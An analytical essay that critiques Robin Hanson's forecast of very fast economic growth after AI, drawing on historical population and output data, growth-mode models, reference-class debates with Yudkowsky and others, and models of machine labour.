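Other datasets are a weaker check than one might hope. Newberry compared six and found that nearly all rest on educated guesses, often small adjustments to earlier guesses. Both Kremer and HYDE, the database Newberry thinks best for the last 7,000 years, rely mainly on the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones drew on work from decades earlier, and they based their figure for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. De Long notes that close agreement among the estimates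 does not make them correct.

Growth rates fitted to such numbers can be artifacts of how the estimates were made. One of the datasets is by Colin Clark, and another demographer, John Durand, graded its estimates from A to D. Most got a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a rate of population growth instead of using evidence about the time and place. Fitting a steady growth rate to those estimates only recovers his assumption. Combining sources can instead create a false appearance of sudden growth. In a series from the US Census Bureau, the population appears to surge just before 400 BC, but *World population 500BC* traces the surge to a single figure taken from a different source than the figures around it.

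Hanson's paper gives an average error for each fit but no margin of error for each doubling time. In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Roodman complains that hardly anyone in this literature states how the errors should behave, so it is hard to judge how well any model fits. A figure like 909 years therefore looks much more exact than the guesses behind it.

The data for foragers are even worse, and their measured growth rate depends heavily on the length of the period. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, collected both anthropological and archaeological estimates. Forager populations that anthropologists studied in the twentieth century grew by 0.26 to 2 percent a year. Archaeological estimates, which use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds as a measure of population, are mostly far lower.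 In Australia over the last 5,000 years, and in Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the rate was about 0.04 percent a year, or one doubling every 1,700 years. Hanson's average over two million years is less than a hundredth of that rate.

These figures are compatible if forager populations grew fast and then crashed. Tallavaara and Jørgensen found this pattern in tax records of the Sámi people of northern Europe, who grew by 1 to 3 percent a year in good periods. In northern Finland, their numbers collapsed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game. To see whether archaeologists could detect such swings, the researchers simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. Radiocarbon dates generated from the simulation showed only the long-term average. Present-day foragers also tend to grow by more than 1 percent a year, a rate that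 *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* describes as unsustainable in the long term.

A steady forager growth rate is an average over many booms and crashes. This is a problem for the speed-up ratio because Hanson averages foragers over two million years and farmers over several thousand. Over several thousand years, the foragers in Australia and North America doubled about half as fast as the average farming population. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that early farmers in the Fertile Crescent grew at rates very similar to those of foragers in western North America, which, taken literally, is a speed-up ratio of about one.

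A genetic study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, which Newberry cites, found that population growth became five times as fast with agriculture. The study compared farmers with earlier expansions of foragers, so it probably leaves out the long periods when foragers did not expand. Genetic evidence is also a doubtful guide to population size because, as a commenter on Garfinkel's essay explains, genetic diversity can fall while the population rises when one tribe wipes out and replaces another.

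Farming may have made a difference despite the low ratios, because most of these foragers lived in the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. According to *A model of long-term population growth*, populations on nearly every continent had periods of roughly exponential growth in the Holocene, however they got their food. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that forager populations can grow in the long run only when their environment becomes more productive. If they are right, part of the 250-fold speed-up may come from the climate rather than from farming.

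Hanson could reply that he is interested in the growth of capacity, meaning what people were able to do, and not in every rise and fall of population. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he allows that disasters sometimes interrupted the use of that capacity, and he admits that the data are "pretty poor". The distinction is reasonable, but nobody has measured foragers' capacity separately from their population. HYDE shows essentially no sustained growth among foragers and about 0.1 percent a year among farmers. Dividing by a growth rate of zero gives an infinite ratio, so the published evidence is compatible with almost any speed-up from one upwards.

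### Eras chosen in hindsight

Historians single out the transitions to farming and industry because growth was so much faster afterwards. Selecting the largest speed-ups in the record makes the typical speed-up look larger than it was, just as a list of record floods would exaggerate the height of an ordinary flood.

The selection of transitions affects the forecast. Over the whole record, the doubling time fell from 250,000 years to 15, a speed-up of about 17,000 times. If we divide this into k transitions, the typical (geometric mean) ratio is the k-th root of 17,000, regardless of when each transition happened or how fast the economy grew in the eras between them.

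| Number of past transitions | Typical speed-up ratio | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 26 | 7 months |
| 4 | 11 | 16 months |

Counting three transitions is plausible. Hanson's sum of exponentials has three if its 58-year term counts as a mode, and his paper mentions that economists have modelled the rise of cities as a transition between growth rates. Hanson can reasonably answer that small changes should not count. But then transitions are included partly because their ratios are large, so he cannot also present the large ratios as a finding.

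The same issue comes up within regions. Garfinkel points to radiocarbon studies in which population surges after intensive agriculture begins. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the studies seemed to date that beginning to whenever output started to rise faster. Most of these regions already had some agriculture, and the studies didn't explain why a particular moment should count as the start. Garfinkel agreed that researchers might be choosing the starting point after the fact, and said he didn't know enough to rule it out. Christiano also thought that people take a model with three exponential eras seriously only because of a folk belief that the two revolutions were sudden.

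Forecasts of the next transition have a similar problem. In his Metaculus essay, Erdil considers it highly unlikely that any transition would speed up growth by less than a factor of three. That is sensible if "transition" means a change comparable to the rise of farming or industry, but the forecast then applies only to changes that large. It does not cover a future in which AI doubles the world economy's growth rate and growth stays at that rate.

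### Whether a rough magnitude survives

The best reply is that the argument needs only rough ratios. Guesses about ancient populations could be wrong by a factor of ten without making the past speed-ups small, because each doubling time depends on the logarithm of the population change.

The growth rate for farming is less uncertain. If the usual estimate of 5 million people in 5000 BC is ten times too high, the population doubled about every 670 years until 1500, instead of every 1,000. An industrial economy that doubles every 23 years would still be growing almost 30 times as fast. If the estimate is too low instead, the farming population grew more slowly and the speed-up was larger.

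Foragers' average doubling time has a lower limit that hardly depends on population data. Even if the species had started from two people, it would have needed only 21 doublings to reach 4 million. Spread over two million years, that is one doubling every 95,000 years, which makes farming about 100 times as fast. If the era lasted only 200,000 years, the same starting population gives a doubling time of about 9,600 years and a ratio of nearly 11. Erdil's ratio of 11 is therefore close to the lowest possible value for a foraging era of that length. Faster growth over a few thousand years doesn't affect this limit, because it applies to the average over the whole era.

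The limit depends on treating foraging as one era. Someone who thinks only the last few thousand years of foraging are a fair comparison can still defend a ratio of two. But for anyone who accepts Hanson's three eras, speed-ups of at least tenfold are hard to avoid. Garfinkel, who has very little trust in the early data, also accepts that if growth really came in episodes, it has jumped twice. He thinks at least one more jump would then be more likely than not, though this doesn't indicate how large it would be.

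A tenfold speed-up would shorten a doubling time of 15 years to 18 months, and one of 23 years to a little over two years. The highest ratios in the table of alternatives, at almost 400, give a doubling time of two weeks. The past cases therefore suggest a doubling time of roughly two weeks to two years.

That range assumes that the next speed-up matches a past one, which it might not. If the next ratio comes from the same distribution as the last two, it has a two-in-three chance of exceeding the smaller of them. That means a two-in-three chance that the economy would double in three months or less with the usual figures, or within about two years with a short foraging era and the present growth rate. In the remaining third of cases, the next speed-up is smaller than any before it, and the two past ratios don't show how much smaller.

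## Separate growth modes or one continuous acceleration

Hanson's method of calculating speed-up ratios relies on the growth rate being roughly constant within each era. If the rate instead rose gradually as the economy grew, the ratios and the forecast based on them depend on which dates a historian compares.

### Cutting a smooth curve into eras

The usual model of continuous acceleration ties the growth rate to the size of the economy:

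growth rate = s · Y^B

Here Y is world product, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. For any B above 0, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so output reaches infinity on a definite date.

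One reason to expect such a rule is that many people can use the same idea without using it up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If all four double, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and better technology makes each twice as productive. The larger output allows more investment, so in the next generation all four triple and output rises ninefold.

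Under this rule, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. Counted in doublings, that means

doublings of the growth rate = B × doublings of output

Hanson lists both counts for each of his models, so we can work out what B a smooth curve would need to imitate his transitions:

| Transition | Doublings of output in the old era | Doublings of the growth rate | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming, CES model | 8.9 | 7.9 | 0.89 |
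| Farming to industry, CES model | 7.6 | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| Foraging to farming, sum model | 8.7 | 8.1 | 0.93 |
| Farming to the 58-year term, sum model | 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.52 |
| 58-year term to industry, sum model | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.59 |

Cutting a smooth curve with B near 0.9 into steps of about eight doublings would produce the two CES rows. Hanson treats the similar speed-ups (premise 2) and the similar growth per era (premise 4) as two regularities, but on a smooth curve they are the same one, because steps with equal growth in output always have equal speed-ups.

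Direct estimates of B are below 0.9. Roodman prefers 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and gets values from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on which data he includes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series without the allowance for new goods, and its estimate corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

The CES rows give a higher value partly because they use the fitted 6.3-year doubling time, and partly because they compare the speed-up from farming to industry with the growth before it. We could just as well compare it with the growth during the speed-up. By 2000, world product was 9.2 doublings above where farming alone would have left it, and the observed growth rate had risen 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings. That gives a B of 0.64.

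The value of B matters a lot for the forecast, and so does the length of the steps. The table starts from the 20-year doubling time of the period since 2000:

| Growth in output per step | Speed-up if B is 0.55 | Next doubling time | Speed-up if B is 0.9 | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 5 | 4 years | 12 | 20 months |
| 256-fold | 21 | 11 months | 147 | 7 weeks |
| 4,096-fold | 97 | 11 weeks | 1,800 | 4 days |

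The foraging and farming eras each grew by a factor of a few hundred, so the middle row is the closest match. With Roodman's B, that much growth produces a 21-fold speed-up, well short of the observed 250-fold and 60-fold speed-ups. But if the curve is smooth, there is no historical reason to prefer the middle row to the other two, and the ratio method could give anything from four days to four years.

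### How well a smooth curve fits

Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola did much worse than his models with separate modes, but it included no randomness. Roodman's version adds random shocks with lasting effects, so a plague or a lost invention can delay later growth. He fitted it to data from 10,000 BC onwards and used it to simulate alternative histories. In one of the twenty he plots, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of simulations.

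The model is less successful at predicting each data point from earlier ones. Using data up to 1700, it places actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its predicted distribution. Output in 1870 and 1913 also falls above the 90th percentile, although the data used for those predictions include some of the industrial speed-up. All four values since 1990 fall at low percentiles. Roodman takes the three high values as a strong sign that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

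Roodman's median date for the explosion has also moved. It is 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so adding 19 years of data made the estimate 16 years later.

Growth since then has fallen further behind. Roodman also draws a simple curve through history that reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. On that curve, the economy grows by 6.4 percent in 2019 and 8.5 percent in 2026, and by about two thirds between those years. According to the IMF's figures, it actually grew by about a quarter.

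In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as people had fewer children even though they were getting richer. This broke the link from more output to more people that had helped drive the acceleration.

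The growth slowdown does not clearly support separate modes, because Hanson's CES model also predicted that growth would keep rising. The simplest version of the separate-modes view fits recent decades best. In that version, the industrial mode has already reached full speed, with the economy doubling every 15 to 20 years.

### The argument between Christiano, Garfinkel and Erdil

Much of the debate about the two readings took place in online comments. Commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano argued that a good fit is weak evidence for separate modes. He had fitted curves to histories simulated with continuous random models, and two unrelated curves joined together often fitted well even though the simulations had no separate modes. A model with more parameters can fit more of the noise, and Hanson's models have eight parameters while Roodman's has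 four.

A commenter on Erdil's essay similarly predicted that ten random histories from Roodman's model would look about as much like a sum of exponentials as real history does. Erdil agreed that this was worth testing. The commenter also said that exponentials he fitted to data up to some year predicted the next century badly. Hanson's test on data up to 1900 is a partial counterexample, since his sum model predicted twentieth-century growth well, though his CES model did not.

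The two readings differ most on the farming era, when growth should have been steady if farming was a separate mode. Garfinkel fitted the continuous rule to population estimates from 10,000 BC onward, adding later dates one at a time. The exponent was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals made it positive, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Including the industrial era raises the exponent, but a single jump in growth around 1700 would also raise it, so that result fits both readings.

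Christiano preferred to compare dates that are far apart. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The usual estimates are nearer 40-fold, so growth must have sped up within the farming era. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is much closer to the usual estimates. Christiano accepted that the ancient figures could easily be that wrong. This leaves very little evidence either way from the farming era, the long period that could best distinguish separate growth modes from one continuous acceleration.

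The data since 1500 are better, and Christiano said that three exponentials fit them "terribly". That is true of a simple sum of three exponentials, but Hanson's CES model avoids the problem by making the change to industry very gradual. His preferred model is therefore close to a continuous acceleration in the industrial era. Garfinkel replied that a real transition need not look like a sum of two exponentials, because industry spread unevenly between countries and crops from the Americas gave population a one-off boost.

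Garfinkel bases his own case for separate eras more on how people lived than on growth curves. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, and human evolution may have driven most of their growth. Farming economies grew by clearing land and improving crops, but they got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood. Industrial economies removed that limit with fossil fuels and added organised research. He also thinks a rule based on size does not easily explain why industry began in Britain when China had about 30 times as many people.

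Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all happen together. Garfinkel thought something had. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. On China, Christiano pointed out that random delays of about 500 years are normal in Roodman's model, and guessed that China would have industrialised within a few centuries anyway.

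He was more open to a real break between foraging and farming. If people both find and grow food, and only the amount they grow expands, total growth will jump once farming supplies most of the food. The argument for a separate mode is therefore stronger for the transition to farming, which has the worst data, than for the better-documented transition, which looks gradual.

Erdil's main objection to continuous acceleration was that income per person in Britain and the United States has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries. The commenter replied that British income per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and rose fivefold in the twentieth, so the growth rate about doubled from one century to the next. Continuous acceleration would have implied a quadrupling, so British history fits neither pattern very well.

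A sharp upturn in English income per person in the mid-seventeenth century had helped convince Erdil that growth changed suddenly. But the upturn does not appear in total output, so he accepted that the Civil War might have disturbed an otherwise smooth trend. He still thought the economy had gone through distinct phases.

A third possibility is that growth is not exponential even within an era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. For the distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds linear growth with occasional changes of slope. Growth would then still have separate periods, but without the constant doubling times that Hanson's ratios need. Total output also depends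 on population and capital, however, so additive productivity growth doesn't rule out roughly exponential growth in world product.

### What each reading predicts

In Hanson's forecast, growth jumps to a new rate and stays there for a while. Under continuous acceleration, it keeps rising until some limit stops it. The table applies the continuous rule, with B at 0.55 and no random shocks, to an economy that now doubles every 20 years:

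| Output compared with today | Doubling time | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 years | 17 |
| 8 times | 6 years | 36 |
| 64 times | 2 years | 47 |
| 512 times | 8 months | 51 |
| 4,096 times | 11 weeks | 52 |

This is slower than Roodman's forecast because it starts from the present growth rate, which is well below the rate his model predicts. Under both readings, the economy eventually doubles in weeks, but the continuous one gives much more warning. On the continuous curve, an economy that doubles every 12 years is about 31 years from the point where the curve reaches infinity. In the slower of Hanson's scenarios, the economy reaches that same growth rate only five years before it is doubling in less than five weeks.

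To separate the two views more cleanly, Erdil suggested checking whether world product grows more than eightfold in the time its previous doubling took. With B at 0.55 and no shocks, the continuous rule always gives roughly a threefold rise over that time, so an eightfold rise would point to a break. Erdil thought this had happened twice, around the two great transitions. The commenter accepted at most one case, and said that even that one relied on guesses about early populations.

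The continuous rule predicts no final growth rate, so the outcome depends on what stops the acceleration. Roodman points out that new technology takes time to spread and that the economy needs energy and natural resources. In one of his simulations, growth uses up resources faster than they regenerate, and explosive growth turns into collapse. The same limits could apply to separate growth modes. In his comments on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman notes that if Hanson's pattern continued past the next transition, another could follow within days and shorten the doubling time to seconds.

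In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky thinks that past data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, but he is far from sure. If better data ruled it out, he would still see a good chance of explosive growth this century, because a series of past growth modes suggests that another could come, though he considers this argument somewhat weaker. He also allows for a mixture, in which growth accelerated continuously in some periods and moved between separate modes in others.

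## Whether the next transition should resemble the earlier ones

Suppose that growth did come in separate modes, and that the speed-ups of 250 for farming and 60 for industry are about right. To forecast a new transition from these two, Hanson assumes that its speed-up comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones (premise 5).

### What would justify the assumption

A long record of similar cases can justify a forecast even when nobody knows what causes the pattern. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. A forecaster could rely on their answer about past work without knowing why students finish later than they expect, because the next essay differs from the earlier ones no more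 than those differed from each other.

Hanson has only two past transitions, or three if brain growth is included, so he can't rely on a long record. His forecast could instead rest on a cause that the transitions share, just as an engineer who knows why two bridges collapsed can say something useful about a third.

Hanson suggests scale as the shared cause, since a new growth mode may need a large or advanced enough economy. He applies this idea to both transitions in a 2008 online exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his account, farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live off those near one place. He guesses that industry needed networks of science-like specialists, which a smaller or sparser economy could not support. He also acknowledges that scholars have long disputed the causes of both transitions.

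Scale could explain when transitions happen, but not how much growth speeds up afterwards. Farming economies grew about as fast as people could clear land, improve crops and raise children, while industrial economies grow about as fast as people can build machines and develop new techniques. Hanson gives no reason why the ratio between such different rates should be similar each time, but the forecast of weeks or months depends on it.

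### The case for using the pattern anyway

Hanson's main defence is that the past transitions are, as he writes in IEEE Spectrum, "some of the few concrete guides available" to what another one might look like. This argument doesn't require knowing what caused them. People who ignore the past transitions usually assume that growth will continue at about its present rate, which is also an extrapolation and would have failed at both earlier transitions.

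Hanson, the pattern's main advocate, is far from certain that it will continue. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 how surprised he would be if it didn't, Hanson put the probability of a break at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson predicted the same doubling time whatever the next big innovation was. Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought one month was much too slow for an AI that could redesign itself. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. He did not think every innovation would have the same effect, but he didn't know which would come next.

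That is a reasonable answer, but it means the estimate is useful only until more is known about what will cause the next transition. An insurer may charge everyone of the same age the same premium, then adjust a customer's premium after seeing their medical records. Similarly, someone who learns that the next transition will come from a particular kind of AI needs an estimate for that kind of AI.

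Hanson also argues in his defence that his critics have no better way to estimate a growth rate. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he writes that they "only appeal to uncertainty". The reply there was that there are probably simple AI designs that could plan their way to almost any outcome, and that we can learn more about such a future from computer science than from historical trends.

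Hanson is right that the reply contains no growth rate, but the lack of an alternative doesn't make his number accurate. Someone can have good reasons to expect very fast growth without having a good way to estimate how fast. The historical ratios also aren't the only basis for a rate, since Hanson also uses the time factories take to produce their own mass in equipment.

### Reference class tennis

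The debate over AI gives players of what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis" several sets of past cases to choose from:

| Set of past cases | Who uses it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | Hanson | The whole economy moves to a much faster growth rate |
| The origin of life and the start of human design | Yudkowsky | A break far larger than farming or industry |
| The steady improvement of computer chips | The inventor Ray Kurzweil | The same trend continues, even after machines surpass people |
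| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A writer on the forum LessWrong | Nothing happens, since all such beliefs have been false |

Whatever happens, one of these comparisons will look obvious afterwards. If a single AI system takes over within days, people will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to farming, and if nothing happens, to failed prophecies. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warns that when people disagree about which past cases are the obvious comparison, the new case is probably too different from all of them to compare reliably.

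Hanson replies that the value of a comparison depends on how well people have tested the concepts behind it. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he gives the example of a hammer, whose length and head mass determine how hard it hits, while its colour and texture determine how good it looks on a wall. So whether two objects are relevantly similar depends on the question. For questions about growth, he prefers concepts that economists have used and checked for decades. Yudkowsky answers that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI already assumes most of the conclusion.

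Hanson's set of cases has an advantage by his own test, because the question is how fast the economy would grow and his is the only set in the table that consists of growth rates for whole economies. The origin of life has no economic doubling time, and failed prophecies are relevant only to whether a change will happen at all.

Economists have tested concepts about innovation and growth, mostly within industrial economies. They have not tested the idea that speed-ups between eras come from a stable distribution, and they could hardly do so with only two cases. Hanson's forecast depends on this untested idea as well as on the established concepts.

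### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's other main objection comes from macroeconomics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and called this relationship the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a time when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped restraining inflation in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers began to plan for inflation. The curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

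In what is now known as the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern in people's behaviour can break down when the conditions that produced it change. To predict what happens under new conditions, economists therefore need to model what stays the same, such as people's preferences, the available technology and resource limits.

Yudkowsky argues that a past growth rate need not hold once the speed of the thinking behind it changes. Computing speed has doubled roughly every 18 months, but human engineers produced that improvement. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the newest chips, the first doubling would take 18 months and each later one half as long as the one before, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe this literally, but uses it to show that the 18-month figure depends on how fast engineers think.

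He also describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that number had been about 0.6 percent higher, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, because it would no longer have had to wait for the 0.6 percent of neutrons that appear only after a delay. Fermi knew about this possible 1,200-fold speed-up because he understood how the reaction worked, and he could not have inferred it from the earlier doublings.

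In 2008 Yudkowsky listed four features of advanced AI. He thought any one of them would prevent us from using human economic growth to estimate the doubling time of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep designing better AI systems:

- An AI could redesign all of itself, including the parts that do the redesigning.
- It could think at the speed of transistors. (Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second.)
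- It could use molecular manufacturing, which means building things with atomic precision.
- One mind could create another and choose its motives.

Hanson replied that people have always improved their own ways of making improvements, and that manufacturing has long been getting more precise, so further progress of either kind would continue the old system rather than replace it. A reader added that engineers already use computers to design chips, and that each generation of chips needs more computer help just to keep up the pace. If problems get harder as fast as the designers get better, progress might not speed up.

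The Lucas critique is a stronger objection to simpler forecasts than to Hanson's. Someone who extends the industrial growth rate past the arrival of human-level AI makes the Phillips curve mistake. Hanson expects the old rate to break down, and he estimates the size of the next break from earlier ones, which also involved big changes in what drove growth.

But people's brains were much the same before and after both transitions, so neither shows how much growth speeds up when minds change. The foraging era comes closest to a test, because it began with protohumans and ended with modern humans. Hanson gives the whole era a single growth rate. If the growth rate had stayed constant while brains improved that much, this would be good evidence against Yudkowsky's view. However, Hanson's data include only one population estimate between the era's endpoints, and that estimate is probably wrong.

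The critique also doesn't show whether the next speed-up would be larger or smaller than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks it would be larger. Hanson's model of an economy run by brain emulations counts the gain from having more minds, but Yudkowsky expects larger gains from faster minds and the largest from better-designed ones. Hanson answered that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean it is negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this in general, but thought that in this case the omission made the estimate predictably too low.

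Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. In Yudkowsky's view, the most important innovations change the process of innovation itself, as human culture, writing and science did. Hanson took this to mean that the rise of humans should have increased growth far more than farming or industry did. But he estimated that all three speed-ups were similar in size, though his estimate for the first relies on the doubtful comparison with brain growth. Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about how fast knowledge improves, which may take a long time to affect population or output.

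This answer protects Yudkowsky's theory from Hanson's data, but also makes it hard to derive an economic growth rate from the theory. Yudkowsky admits that his arguments support only loose, qualitative predictions. He thinks Hanson should be just as uncertain, and that nobody knows enough to predict a doubling time of between a month and a year. He concedes, though, that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious way to argue.

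### Whether two events form a series

Some critics doubt that there is a pattern to extend. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objected to Erdil's description of farming and industry as "phase" transitions. The word suggests that a simple law produces one phase after another, but the two events may have had little in common. Holtz thought "periods" would be less misleading, and pointed out that even Kurzweil's technology trends have dozens of data points each.

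Erdil agreed that his essay had not justified the word "phase", though he thought more detailed evidence did. He also argued that the usual alternative, the assumption in many economic models that productivity growth varies randomly around a fixed average, is worse because that average has changed enormously over thousands of years. He thought Kurzweil's trends revealed little about the economy as a whole, however many data points they had.

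Erdil also cited the origin of life to show that big transitions aren't so unusual. Yudkowsky uses the same event for the opposite purpose, as an alternative to farming and industry, which shows how flexible reference classes are.

Erdil's reply works well against someone who assumes the present growth rate will last, but less well against someone who says nobody can forecast growth after such a change. Numerical forecasts need a model, but we don't have to make them.

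The nuclear-bomb example in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also raises the question of how to tell whether a historical pattern applies at all. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, we would estimate the damage from the explosion and the loss of the surrounding region. It would be absurd to object that past economic transitions took centuries and this one would take minutes. But we know that economic history is irrelevant here only because we have already thought about what bombs do.

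Causal reasoning therefore has to come first, and the outside view can't fully replace it. Hanson can accept this, because the definition he quotes in *Outside View of Singularity*, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, requires past cases that are "similar in relevant respects to the present one". Deciding which respects are relevant takes some understanding of causes. Hanson and his critics disagree about how much to trust further causal reasoning. He trusts it less because errors build up quickly in long arguments about details.

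### A forecaster in 1700

We can test Hanson's method on a transition whose outcome we know. If a forecaster in 1700 had Hanson's modern estimates of growth rates under foraging and farming, and assumed that industry would speed up growth by the same factor as farming had, they would have predicted a doubling time of 3.7 years for the industrial economy, but the actual figure was about 15 years.

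The forecast changes a lot with the assumptions:

| What the forecaster assumes | Forecast doubling time | Compared with 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Farming growth continues | 909 years | 60 times too slow |
| The speed-up to farming repeats | 3.7 years | 4 times too fast |
| The same, starting from the growth rate of 1500 to 1700 | 1 year | 14 times too fast |
| The speed-up from brain growth to foraging repeats | 6 years | 2.5 times too fast |
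| The speed-up to farming repeats, but foraging lasted a tenth as long | 36 years | 2.4 times too slow |
| The genetic estimate of the speed-up to farming repeats | 180 years | 12 times too slow |

Every forecast that includes a speed-up comes closer than the one that assumes no change. This gives Hanson some support, since even a very rough reference class would have been better than none. However, the main result only restates that one past speed-up was about four times as large as the other, so it isn't additional evidence that the method works.

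The method also does much worse if we compare predicted output rather than doubling times. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 100-fold in a century. With a doubling time of 3.7 years, it would grow more than 100-million-fold, and at the farming rate it would grow by 8 percent. A forecaster who expected no change would underestimate output by a factor of roughly 90, while one who used Hanson's method would overestimate it by a factor of more than a million. The method would have given good warning that growth could change enormously, despite being a terrible guide to output.

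A forecast of the industrial transition based on the farming one would also have badly underestimated how long it took. In Hanson's preferred model, the change to farming took about 1 percent of a foraging doubling time. One percent of farming's 909-year doubling time is about nine years, but the change to industry took at least two centuries. The looser claim that a transition takes less than one doubling time of the old economy would have been correct.

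On timing, Erdil's formula would have been no more useful than the count of doublings, which pointed to about the year 3200. Foraging had ended after 8.9 doublings, and farming had gone through about 7.2 by 1700. With only those two facts, the chance that farming lasts at least x more doublings is

P(at least x more) = 16.1 / (16.1 + x)

A century was then about a ninth of a doubling time, so the formula gives a 0.7 percent chance of a transition within a century and a 2 percent chance within three. One unlikely event doesn't refute the formula, but a forecaster who trusted it would have ignored the possibility of a transition just as one was beginning.

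In 1700, simple causal reasoning would have improved the forecast of a 3.7-year doubling time. Children take more than a decade to become workers, so a human population can hardly double much faster than every 20 years. Even at that rate, output per person would have had to grow by about 16 percent a year for total output to double every 3.7 years. A forecaster who thought that implausible would have correctly predicted slower growth.

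Today the same reasoning might not justify forecasting slower growth. Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum that people could make machine workers in much less time than it takes to raise and educate human ones. The limit that made 3.7 years implausible in 1700 would then no longer apply, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could produce more machines.

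## Whether an AI economy could double in weeks or months

How fast machines could produce more machines is partly an engineering question, and several researchers have estimated it without using the historical ratios. With present technology, a fully automated economy could probably double every one to two years. Doubling in weeks or months would also require new production methods, and there is less evidence that an economy could grow that fast.

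### Why workers limit growth today

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson estimates that a factory usually takes between a few weeks and a few months to produce goods worth as much as its own equipment. World output takes 15 to 20 years to double because most new equipment needs people to run it, and people take much longer to produce than equipment.

In a growth model that Hanson published in 1998, doubling a country's machines and buildings while its workforce stays the same raises output by 41 percent. Doubling them again costs twice as much and raises output by another 41 percent, so each new machine adds less than the one before. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that extra factories would stand empty. People therefore consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment.

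Machines that could do any human job would remove this limit. Factories could then make the workers as well as the tools, and doubling both would double output. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = A·K, in which K is the capital stock and A is the output per year from each unit of capital. If owners reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate is

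g = s·A − d

This kind of growth needs no new inventions, but the formula shows how demanding Hanson's forecast is. For the economy to double every month, g must be about 8.3 per year. Even if owners reinvested everything and nothing wore out, the economy would have to produce the value of its entire capital stock every six weeks. To double every two weeks, it would have to produce that much about every three weeks.

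### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what machine workers would do to a standard model of growth:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost too much, so nobody builds them. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many as the economy can use, and the steady growth rate changes:

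before: g = (a + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

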